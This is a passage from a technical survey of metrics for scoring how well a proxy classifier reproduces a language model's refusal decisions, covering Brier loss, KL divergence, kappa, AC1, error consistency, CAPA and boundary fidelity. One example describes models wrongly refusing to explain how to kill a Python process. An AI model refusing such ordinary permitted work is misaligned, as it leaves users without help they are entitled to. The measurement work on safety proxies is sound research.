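This squared probability disagreement ranges from 0, when the two classifiers assign the same probability of refusal to each prompt, to 1, when on every prompt one classifier assigns refusal a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0.

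Burger connects it to the Brier loss, a standard score for probability forecasts. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with a refusal counted as 1 and compliance as 0. If the target refuses a prompt with probability $f$, a proxy that forecasts $g$ has an expected loss of

$$f(1-g)^2 + (1-f)g^2 = (g-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The first term on the right is zero when the proxy forecasts exactly $f$. The remaining term, $f(1-f)$, is the expected loss that remains even then, because individual responses vary. Subtracting it leaves $(g-f)^2$, so the squared disagreement is the proxy's expected extra Brier loss compared with a forecast of $f$. For example, if the target refuses 70% of the time and the proxy forecasts 90%, the proxy's expected loss is 0.25, while a 70% forecast has an expected loss of 0.21. The difference is 0.04, or 0.2 squared.

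Researchers who have recorded only one response per prompt can't calculate $D$ directly, but the identity lets them compare proxies by their average Brier loss over those responses. Since $f(1-f)$ is the same for every proxy, the proxy with the lowest average loss is also the closest to the target, given enough prompts. However, the researchers can't tell how much of that loss comes from the proxy and how much from the target's randomness.

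Sampling error shrinks slowly as researchers collect more responses. If they estimate $f$ from $m$ responses, sampling error adds an average of $f(1-f)/m$ to the squared disagreement. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, it still adds 0.025 with ten responses, as much as a real error of about 16 percentage points would.

Squared disagreement is insensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 50 tries, and the proxy estimates once in 1,000. The squared gap is 0.00036, the same as when a proxy estimates 51.9% and the true rate is 50%, though the first error could matter far more to a safety team.

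Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, treats the two errors very differently. For a choice between refusing and complying, it is

$$\text{KL}(f \,\|\, g) = f\ln\frac{f}{g} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-g}$$

Researchers average KL divergence over prompts, as Stanton and colleagues do for teacher and student models. It is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. It is 0.041 for the rare dangerous answer and 0.0007 for the near-even case, so it penalizes the first error more than fifty times as heavily. As a result, a few prompts can dominate the average. If the proxy gives a probability of zero to something the target sometimes does, the divergence is infinite.

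KL divergence also changes if the proxy and target swap places. Klabunde and colleagues describe a common alternative, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each forecast is from the average of the two. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Researchers can also compare log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretch out the scale near 0 and 1. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used them to score simple copies of models that predict death or dependency in patients. Copies built by a language model differed from the originals by 0.126 on average, while an analyst's copies differed by 0.186. A gap of 0.126 is about three percentage points for probabilities near 50%, but about a tenth of a percentage point for those near 1%.

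Relative error is a poor choice for probabilities because the score depends on whether they are expressed as refusal or compliance. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses label agreement for classifiers. For models that predict quantities, it divides the gap between each pair of predictions by the larger of the two, then subtracts the average from 1. Under this second formula, refusal probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would have a fidelity of 0.50, but the same forecasts expressed as compliance probabilities, 0.99 and 0.98, would score 0.99.

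### Scores relative to a baseline

A squared disagreement of 0.01 is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the target was to predict. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, adjusts for this by dividing by the variance of the target's outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the proxy matches its target perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the target's average for every prompt. $R^2$ has no lower limit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses $R^2$ to score explanations and treats those with negative values as worse than a constant prediction.

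The variance depends on the prompts. If the target's refusal probability is 0.02 on half of them and 0.98 on the other half, a disagreement of 0.01 gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the same disagreement gives an $R^2$ of 0. A test set of obvious refusals and obvious answers therefore makes a proxy look better.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar dependence on the data when he trained linear copies of networks. His copy of a network that predicts California house prices had an $R^2$ of about 0.65 on homes in the middle of the income range, but 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth. He also found that high agreement with a network did not ensure accurate predictions. A linear copy of a network for medical insurance costs had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear model trained directly on the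 costs had an $R^2$ of 0.78.

Burger's Target-Model Skill score allows the researcher to choose a baseline other than the average. For a reference predictor $r$, tested on the same prompts, it is

$$\text{TMS}(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

A score of 1 means the proxy matches the target exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. The score is undefined if the reference itself matches the target exactly. If the reference is the target's average, the score equals $R^2$.

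The table lists refusal probabilities for four hypothetical prompts. One reference always gives the average, and the other is a harm detector built without access to the target's decisions.

| | Target | Proxy | Constant | Harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
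| Squared disagreement with target | | 0.0275 | 0.1000 | 0.0150 |

The proxy's skill is $1 - 0.0275/0.1000 = 0.725$ against the constant and $1 - 0.0275/0.0150 = -0.83$ against the harm detector. The proxy captures much of the variation in the target's behavior, but the harm detector predicts that behavior better, even though it was built without information about this target. A skill score therefore means little unless the researcher names the reference. The score also depends on where the test inputs lie. In one of Burger's experiments, it was much lower near the decision boundary than over the wider region.

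### Local fidelity

LIME fits a separate simple model around each input that it explains. For a text prompt, it creates many variants by deleting words at random and gets the target's output for each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the original. The linear model can use only a limited number of words, so that a person can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues measure its error as

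$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z)\right)^2 \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $z$ is a variant and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and has no fixed maximum, since it is a sum over however many variants the researcher generates.

For the question about killing a Python process, the variants might include "How do I kill a process?" and "do I Python". A user might type the first but not the second, and a good match on fragments like the second is weak evidence of a good match on real prompts. The result also depends on $\sigma$, because distant variants influence the fit when it is large, and few variants have much weight when it is small. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a locally faithful explanation can still be wrong about the model elsewhere.

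Later papers also report local fidelity but use different formulas. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) takes the square root of the mean squared gap over 50,000 synthetic points within a fixed radius. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) uses several scores, including an $R^2$ that gives each variant its own weight. Two local fidelity figures are comparable only if they use the same formula and the same way of generating variants.

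### Matching outputs, different reasons

Burger used LIME to test whether explanations with similar fidelity also give similar reasons. The target was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on US census records. Its six inputs were age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger drew 1,500 samples from the 150 most similar training records and fitted a linear model to the forest's outputs. He then tested this model on the 50 most similar people in a held-out set.

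He repeated this with five ways of drawing the samples. The reference scheme kept each record intact, and a second was a fresh draw by the same method. The other three shuffled values between records, which broke up the natural combinations of features.

| Sampling scheme | Held-out squared error | Top-ranked feature differs from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Intact records (reference) | 0.00642 | – |
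| Intact records, fresh draw | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |

The errors are almost identical, but the feature with the largest weight changed in up to a fifth of cases. Some of these changes are due to chance, as the fresh draw shows, and some may be minor, since two features with nearly equal weights can easily swap places. Still, shuffling at least doubled the rate of change without a comparable effect on the error, so a researcher could not have used the error to decide which explanation to believe.

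In a separate test by Burger, LIME's own sampling method changed the top feature in 90% of cases. But its error was much higher, at 0.01718, so this result doesn't show that equally good fits can lead to different explanations. These linear models can also produce values below 0 or above 1, so Burger calls the error a disagreement in outputs rather than probabilities.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) note in *ExplainReduce* that many different local models can fit the same data point almost equally well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that matching predictions did not guarantee matching attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A proxy could therefore predict a refusal correctly because of the word "kill" when the target model refused for some other reason, and none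 of the scores below would detect the difference.

| Score | Range | What it needs | What it detects | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0 to 1 | A label from each classifier | How often decisions match | Confidence, or which kind of error is more common |
| Precision and recall | 0 to 1 | The same labels | False alarms and missed refusals, separately | Confidence, or how many prompts both would answer |
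| F1 | 0 to 1 | The same labels | Whether either precision or recall is low | Which of the two is low, or how far a high refusal rate inflates the score |
| Squared probability disagreement | 0 to 1 | Refusal probabilities from both | The size of the gaps | Large relative errors about rare behavior |
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | Refusal probabilities, with none of the proxy's at exactly 0 or 1 | Overconfidence about rare behavior | Whether a few extreme prompts dominate the average |
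| $R^2$ | Minus infinity to 1 | Target probabilities that vary between prompts | Improvement over a constant prediction | Whether the prompts were easy to tell apart |
| Target-Model Skill | Minus infinity to 1 | Refusal probabilities and a named reference | Improvement over that reference | The absolute size of the error |
| Local fidelity (LIME's loss) | 0 upward | Target outputs on many variants of one prompt | A poor match close to that prompt | Behavior on other prompts |

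## Correcting for agreement that would occur anyway

A proxy can agree with its target model without having learned anything about it. If the target refuses 1% of prompts, a proxy that never predicts refusal agrees with it 99% of the time. That proxy's F1 for refusals is 0, but a proxy that always predicts refusal can have a fairly high F1. The model in *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* refused 2,728 of 5,234 prompts, so a proxy that always predicted refusal would have had an F1 of about 0.69 on them.

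An accurate harm detector with no access to the target also matches many of its decisions, because both usually get the answer right. Standard statistical corrections account for agreement that comes from the refusal rate, but not for agreement that comes from shared accuracy.

### Four corrections for chance

The common corrections all use one formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

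Here $A_o$ is raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1, and agreement at the chance level scores 0. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, stress that nobody observes $A_e$. It is calculated from an assumption about how the two raters would behave without the agreement of interest, and each coefficient is based on a different one. In the table, $p_T$ is the share of prompts the target refuses, $p_P$ is the share the proxy predicts it will refuse, and $\bar{p}$ is their average.

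| Coefficient | Chance term $A_e$ | Assumed behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | $p_T p_P + (1-p_T)(1-p_P)$ | Each refuses at random, at its own rate |
| Scott's pi | $\bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2$ | Both refuse at random, at their average rate |
| PABAK | $1/2$ | Each tosses a fair coin |
| Gwet's AC1 | $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ | Each tosses a fair coin, but only on some prompts |

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa. Its chance term is fixed at $1/2$, so it equals $2A_o - 1$ and ranks proxies in the same order as raw agreement, $A_o$.

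Suppose a target refuses 100 of 10,000 prompts, and a proxy catches 80 of those refusals and raises 20 false alarms.

| | Target refuses | Target complies |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicts refusal | 80 | 20 |
| Proxy predicts compliance | 20 | 9,880 |

Raw agreement is 99.6%. Both classifiers refuse 1% of the prompts, so kappa's chance term is $0.01^2 + 0.99^2 = 0.9802$, while AC1's is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$. This gives

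$$\kappa = \frac{0.996 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.80 \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.996 - 0.0198}{1 - 0.0198} \approx 0.996$$

The next table compares this proxy with one that never predicts refusal and one that flags a random 1% of the prompts.

| Proxy | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pi | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80 of 100 refusals | 99.6% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Never predicts refusal | 99.0% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
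| Flags 1% at random | 98.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.960 | 0.980 |

Kappa and pi separate the working proxy from the useless ones. PABAK and AC1 give all three more than 0.95.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one classifier copies another's answer with a fixed probability, and otherwise answers at random with the same refusal rate, kappa equals the probability of copying. A proxy that copied 80% of the target's decisions and guessed the rest in this way would therefore have a kappa of 0.80. But a proxy with that kappa may not have copied anything, since a good harm detector could produce the same counts of agreement and disagreement.

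### The kappa paradox

Kappa can be near zero even when two raters agree on almost everything, a result known as the kappa paradox. In *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had two doctors check each of 2,000 answers to medical questions. Both doctors approved 1,804 of the answers, both rejected 4, and they split on the other 192. They agreed 90.4% of the time and AC1 was 0.894, but kappa was −0.011. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that kappa is uninformative for ratings this lopsided.

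*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how kappa changes with the balance of "yes" and "no" ratings when agreement stays fixed. Two examiners gave 53 of 60 eyes the same rating, "yes" for 52 and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. When the 53 matching ratings were instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa, and AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* gives his fuller argument. Raters classify textbook cases with little error and guess only on hard ones, but kappa's chance term is calculated as if every rating were a guess, so in his view kappa subtracts far too much. AC1 instead estimates how often at least one rater guesses. Guesses would be spread evenly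 over the two labels, so a lopsided split suggests that there were few of them. The estimate is $4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a lopsided one. Two raters would agree by luck on half of these cases, so the chance term is $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. AC1 is meant to measure how often the raters would agree if the cases on which they agreed by luck were removed.

Some statistical comparisons favor AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) tested ten coefficients on all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases, and ranked AC1 a close second to a coefficient with the same formula as PABAK. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

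Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa. They note that $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ is also the probability that two independent raters with the same refusal rate *disagree*. If raw agreement stays the same while the labels become more lopsided, kappa falls and AC1 rises. In their example, two raters each give a positive rating to 90% of cases and agree on only 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

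Vach and Gerke also object to describing AC1 with a popular verbal scale for kappa, which labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". The scale is poorly justified even for kappa. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that the scale's creators, Landis and Koch, acknowledged that the cutoffs were arbitrary.

Another defense of kappa is that a low value can reflect a real difficulty. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who argued that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the cases are all much alike. This was true of the answers the doctors rated, each of which had about a 95% chance of approval. Two doctors approving answers at random at that rate would have agreed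 on 90.5% of them and jointly rejected about five. The real doctors jointly rejected four. Kappa therefore accurately reflected that one doctor's rejection gave no indication of whether the other would reject the same answer, and AC1 accurately reflected that both doctors approved most answers.

For a safety proxy, the rare label is usually the important one, which favors kappa. Gwet's account of guessing also fits a proxy poorly, because a linear probe always gives the same output for the same hidden state. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) relied on raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa, which was 0.000 on some sets of ratings because one annotator always chose the common label. But a proxy that never predicts refusal should score zero.

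Kappa depends on the refusal rate in the test set. Suppose a proxy catches 90% of the target's refusals and raises false alarms on 5% of the prompts the target answers. With these error rates fixed, kappa and AC1 are both 0.85 if the target refuses half the prompts. If it refuses 1%, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.95. The low kappa reflects a real problem, since only 15% of the predicted refusals are now correct. But a reader who saw kappas of 0.85 and 0.25 in two papers might wrongly conclude that one proxy was much better. Researchers can prevent this by publishing all four counts. Menzner and Leidner also recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that researchers can't pick the one with the highest value afterwards.

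### When both classifiers are usually right

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from how often each classifier refuses, but not for agreement that arises because both are accurate. Suppose half of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the target decides correctly on 95% of the harmful prompts and 95% of the harmless ones. A control proxy (a comparison classifier built without access to the target's decisions) is just as accurate, and its errors are independent of the target's. Both are right on 9,025 prompts and both are wrong on 25, so they agree on 90.5%. Each refuses half the prompts, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. On Landis and Koch's scale this is almost perfect agreement, even though the two classifiers share only their skill at detecting harm.

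Geirhos and colleagues developed a correction for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), where they compared image classifiers with people. When two classifiers are both highly accurate, the many answers they both get right reveal little about whether they work alike, so their few errors are the most informative. Error consistency applies kappa's formula to whether each answer was correct:

$$\text{EC} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} \qquad c_{exp} = \alpha_T\,\alpha_P + (1-\alpha_T)(1-\alpha_P)$$

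Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of prompts on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $\alpha_T$ and $\alpha_P$ are the task accuracies of the target and the proxy. With only two possible decisions, two wrong answers must match, so $c_{obs}$ equals raw agreement.

The control proxy's $c_{exp}$ is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, the same as its raw agreement, so its error consistency is zero. The table compares the control proxy with an extracted proxy that is also 95% accurate but repeats 300 of the target's 500 errors.

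| | Control proxy | Extracted proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Error consistency | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Target's errors reproduced | 5% | 60% |

Only the extracted proxy repeats the target's mistakes more often than expected from accuracy alone. Error consistency reveals this difference, while raw agreement and kappa make the two proxies look similar.

Error consistency works best when the two classifiers are about equally accurate. If the target is 95% accurate and the proxy is 99% accurate, error consistency can't exceed 0.32, even if every one of the proxy's errors is also an error by the target. Klein and colleagues prove that if exactly one classifier is perfect, the score is always zero. Zero is the right score for a perfect harm detector, but near-perfect accuracy also makes the score unstable. They recommend testing on a set where the reference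 classifier is wrong as often as it is right. In their model, the score then equals the share of answers copied, even if the proxy's accuracy differs. For a safety proxy, this would mean collecting many of the target's errors and adding an equal number of its correct decisions. The score would not measure fidelity on ordinary traffic.

Error consistency also needs a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues obtain one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of these scores. In their simulations with a true score of 0.5, it was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalyzed two well-known vision benchmarks, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

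Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to language models with a score named Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. If $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the target's and the proxy's refusal probabilities, CAPA uses error consistency's formula with

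$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i)\,g(x_i) + \big(1-f(x_i)\big)\big(1-g(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

and replaces each accuracy in $c_{exp}$ with the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct decision. With more than two options, the formula also spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones.

*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the treatment of wrong answers using six questions with three possible answers each. Two raters get the same five right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Kappa is 0.71. Error consistency would be 1, because both raters are wrong on the same question. Mishra and colleagues calculate a CAPA of 0.45, which becomes 0.43 if a small chance term they omit is included. Distinguishing between wrong answers could matter for a proxy that predicts refusal, partial compliance and full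 compliance. It makes no difference with only two labels, in which case CAPA equals error consistency when each classifier reports a firm label instead of a probability.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be zero even when the proxy forecasts the target perfectly. Suppose the target makes the right decision with probability 0.9 on every prompt, and the proxy forecasts exactly that. Both $c_{obs}$ and $c_{exp}$ are then 0.82, so CAPA is zero. CAPA measures overlap in mistakes, and the target's mistakes here are random, so two samples of its answers would share no more mistakes than chance predicts. Squared probability disagreement is a better measure of whether the forecasts match, and it would be zero here, indicating a perfect match.

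Error consistency and CAPA both need outside labels to determine what counts as an error. People may disagree about whether the model should refuse a borderline request, such as a question about poisons in detective novels. Menzner and Leidner note that disagreement on subjective tasks can reflect real differences in interpretation. A researcher who labels each such request either "harmful" or "harmless" may count a defensible decision as an error.

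Even a few wrong labels can make unrelated classifiers seem to share errors. If 3% of the labels in the example above were wrong at random, the control proxy's error consistency would rise from 0 to 0.33. This happens because both classifiers make the right decision on most of the mislabeled prompts, and each of those prompts then counts as a shared mistake.

### A proxy for a different model as the control

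Two language models can make the same mistakes even if neither copied the other. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. For instance, two developers might train their models on similar refusal examples, and both models might then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. A proxy for one model would then reproduce some of the other's errors, and its error consistency with both would be above zero.

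Research on distillation has a control for agreement that would occur anyway. Stanton and colleagues trained one student network on a teacher's outputs and another, in the same way, on the outputs of an independent teacher. They then compared how often each student agreed with the first teacher. If the two rates are similar, the students agree with that teacher because they have learned the task well, not because one of them copied it.

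To apply this to a safety proxy, a researcher would choose a second language model, $T'$, and use the same prompts and training method to build a proxy for it, $P'$. If the proxies are probes, each reads the hidden states of its own model. The researcher would then compare both with the decisions of the original target:

$$\text{gap} = \Pr\left[P(x)=T(x)\right] - \Pr\left[P'(x)=T(x)\right]$$

If $P$ matches the target on 93% of prompts and $P'$ matches it on 91%, only two percentage points of the agreement are specific to this target.

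The result depends on the choice of $T'$. If $T'$ has a much stricter policy than the target on, say, medical questions, $P'$ will disagree with the target on those questions and $P$ will look better than it should. If the two models have a common ancestor, or one was trained on the other's outputs, $P'$ may agree with the target so often that the comparison hides what $P$ has learned. Ideally, $T'$ would be the target retrained from a different random starting point, but few researchers could afford this for a large language model. A practical alternative is to build control proxies from several models with refusal rates similar to the target's and report the one that agrees most with the target.

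An easier control is a classifier of the same design trained on harm labels from an outside source. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* used a similar comparison for image networks. For each distilled student, the researchers trained a matching student on the same amount of data with ordinary labels, then subtracted its agreement with the teacher from the distilled student's. For a safety proxy, this difference would show how much more agreement with the target came from training on the target's decisions than from training on harm labels. It would not show whether another model's decisions would have worked equally well.

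The distillation results also show why researchers should measure fidelity directly rather than infer it from accuracy. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data of student networks. When teacher and student had the same design, the student's agreement with the teacher rose but its accuracy fell. With a teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose slightly. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the remaining mismatch to difficulty in training, where students failed to match their teachers even on the training images.

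Two later papers, both from 2025, differ on how closely agreement with the teacher tracks performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that the students whose agreement rose most above their twins' also tended to gain the most accuracy. On one set of photographs, with a tenth of the training data, distilled students were about 25 percentage points more accurate than their twins. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found a weak link between agreement and performance in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where even accurate students did not always follow the teacher's reasoning. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the papers studied different tasks and the language-model paper did not subtract a twin's agreement score.

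Some evidence suggests that language models have distinctive patterns of answers that a proxy could learn. Mishra and colleagues gave eight models the same multiple-choice exam in 20 languages. Measured by CAPA, each model's answers generally resembled its own answers in other languages more than they resembled other models' answers in the same language. But the exam tested knowledge, and refusals may be less distinctive.

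### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to rule out.

| Possible explanation for high agreement | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy only matches the refusal rate | Random decisions at each classifier's own rate | Cohen's kappa |
| Both classifiers are accurate | Independent errors at the same accuracies | Error consistency |
| The proxy has learned to detect harm in general | A similar classifier trained on harm labels | Gap in fidelity, or Target-Model Skill |
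| Many models make the same decisions | A proxy built the same way from another model | Gap in fidelity |

The most useful figure to add to raw agreement is the share of the target's own errors that the proxy reproduces:

$$\Pr\left[P(x)=T(x) \mid T(x) \neq y\right]$$

where $y$ is the outside label. A perfect copy scores 100% and a perfect harm detector scores 0%. A control proxy with independent errors scores only its own error rate, 5% in the example above. Unlike kappa or error consistency, the figure needs no explanation of chance terms. "The proxy predicted 300 of the model's 500 mistakes" is easy to understand.

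The share of a model's errors that a proxy reproduces can mislead if researchers report it alone. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, nearly all the small Llama model's errors were failures to refuse, so a proxy that always predicted compliance would reproduce about 97% of them. That proxy would match only about 61% of the model's correct decisions, so researchers should also report the share of correct decisions matched. They should count wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately.

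Running the same calculation on a control proxy is just as important, because wrong labels inflate both proxies' scores. With 3% of labels wrong, the control in the earlier example would appear to reproduce 38% of the target's errors instead of 5%. The target's apparent errors are usually a small part of the test set, so people can recheck the labels on all of them.

Errors that the target makes on only some runs also limit the score, as they limit fidelity through the noise ceiling. Using the majority decision from several responses removes many of them. The researcher also needs enough errors to estimate the score precisely. A target that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 prompts gives only 50 errors, and a measured share of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 errors, or 7,400 prompts, and a target with a lower error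 rate would require more prompts.

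## Agreement near the decision boundary

A proxy can agree with its target model on 99% of prompts and still be wrong about every prompt near the decision boundary. These prompts are usually a small part of a test set, so errors on them barely change the overall agreement rate. They are also the prompts where a safety team most needs a proxy, because almost any classifier can predict that a model will answer a request for a recipe.

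### How an average hides the close cases

Suppose a researcher sorts the test prompts into $K$ groups, with every prompt in exactly one group. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts in group $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the share of that group's prompts on which the proxy and the target disagree. The group adds $w_k\delta_k$ to the overall disagreement rate $\delta$, so

$$\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\delta_k$$

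Burger gives this decomposition for squared probability disagreement, and it holds for any score that is an average over prompts. With two groups, borderline prompts (a share $w$ of the total) and all the others, it becomes

$$\delta = w\,\delta_{near} + (1-w)\,\delta_{far} \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_{near} \le \frac{\delta}{w}$$

The inequality holds because the second term can't be negative. The table shows how little an overall agreement of 99% guarantees.

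| Borderline share of the test set | Lowest possible agreement on borderline prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |

If 1% of the prompts are borderline, overall agreement would have to reach 99.9% to guarantee 90% agreement on them. The noise ceiling is usually below that, so researchers have to score the borderline prompts separately.

An ordinary test set of 1,000 prompts might contain only ten borderline ones, which is too few for a useful estimate. A researcher can collect extra borderline prompts, then recover the ordinary average by weighting the agreement rate for each group by its share of real traffic. Suppose the proxy matches the target on 80% of 400 borderline prompts and 99.5% of 600 settled ones. The plain average over these 1,000 prompts is 91.7%. If borderline prompts make up 1% of real traffic, the agreement on that traffic is $0.01 \times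 80\% + 0.99 \times 99.5\% = 99.3\%$. Both the 80% agreement on borderline prompts and the 99.3% agreement on real traffic are worth reporting.

Burger measured this effect on two-dimensional data. He generated 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents and trained a small neural network to tell the crescents apart. He then picked 50 locations where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, which puts them almost exactly on its decision boundary. Around each location he drew 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic model to the network's decisions on them, and tested the model on 4,500 new points. The skill scores compare the logistic model with a constant prediction equal to the network's average output around that location.

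| Distance from the chosen location | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Disagreement near the boundary was twice the average. The innermost points contributed only about 9% of the total, so a perfect match on them would have lowered overall disagreement from 0.054 to 0.049. At the 50 locations, the model's probability was off by an average of 19 percentage points.

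Training on the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference, so information lost in the labels was not the cause. A more likely cause is that the logistic model's boundary must be straight, and most of the points that determined its position were far from the chosen location. The weights that give close cases little influence on an average score also give them little influence on training. The size of the effect in a language model is unknown, since Burger's data had two dimensions and a hidden state has thousands.

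### Fitting a proxy to the boundary

Earlier research on explaining classifiers found this weakness in LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) defined local fidelity as the accuracy with which the simple model predicts the classifier's decisions inside a sphere around the input. For three inputs from a similar crescent dataset, LIME's fidelity was clearly worse in small spheres than in large ones, because its straight boundary followed the overall shape of the data rather than the nearest part of the classifier's boundary.

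Their solution searches outward from the input until it finds a point that the classifier labels differently, then draws training points around that point so that the simple model trains on examples from both sides of the boundary. They compared it with standard LIME and with a version that gives distant points less weight. They measured the scores in small spheres and averaged them over each dataset.

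| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower weighting | Training at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrower weighting was nearly enough for the crescents but helped little on the other datasets.

The method is hard to extend to inputs with many features. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, note that the number of samples needed to fill a sphere grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plain distance is also not meaningful for data such as images, where a small shift of an object changes many pixels. They instead take nearby training examples that the classifier labels differently and search along the line from the input to each one, halving the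 interval until they reach the boundary. For images, they run the search in a compressed representation learned by a second network.

The choice of region can reverse an explanation. For one patient in a heart disease dataset, the feature counting major blood vessels made a diagnosis much less likely according to LIME, but much more likely according to the boundary method. The results differed because LIME estimated how the probability changed around the patient, while the boundary method identified what would change the diagnosis.

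Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that explanations should depend only on the decision boundary. For example, a rejected mortgage applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, not what would move the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. This argument is weaker for a language model that samples its responses. If the model refuses a prompt 55% of the time, nearly half of the users who send it get an answer, so the refusal probability itself matters to users.

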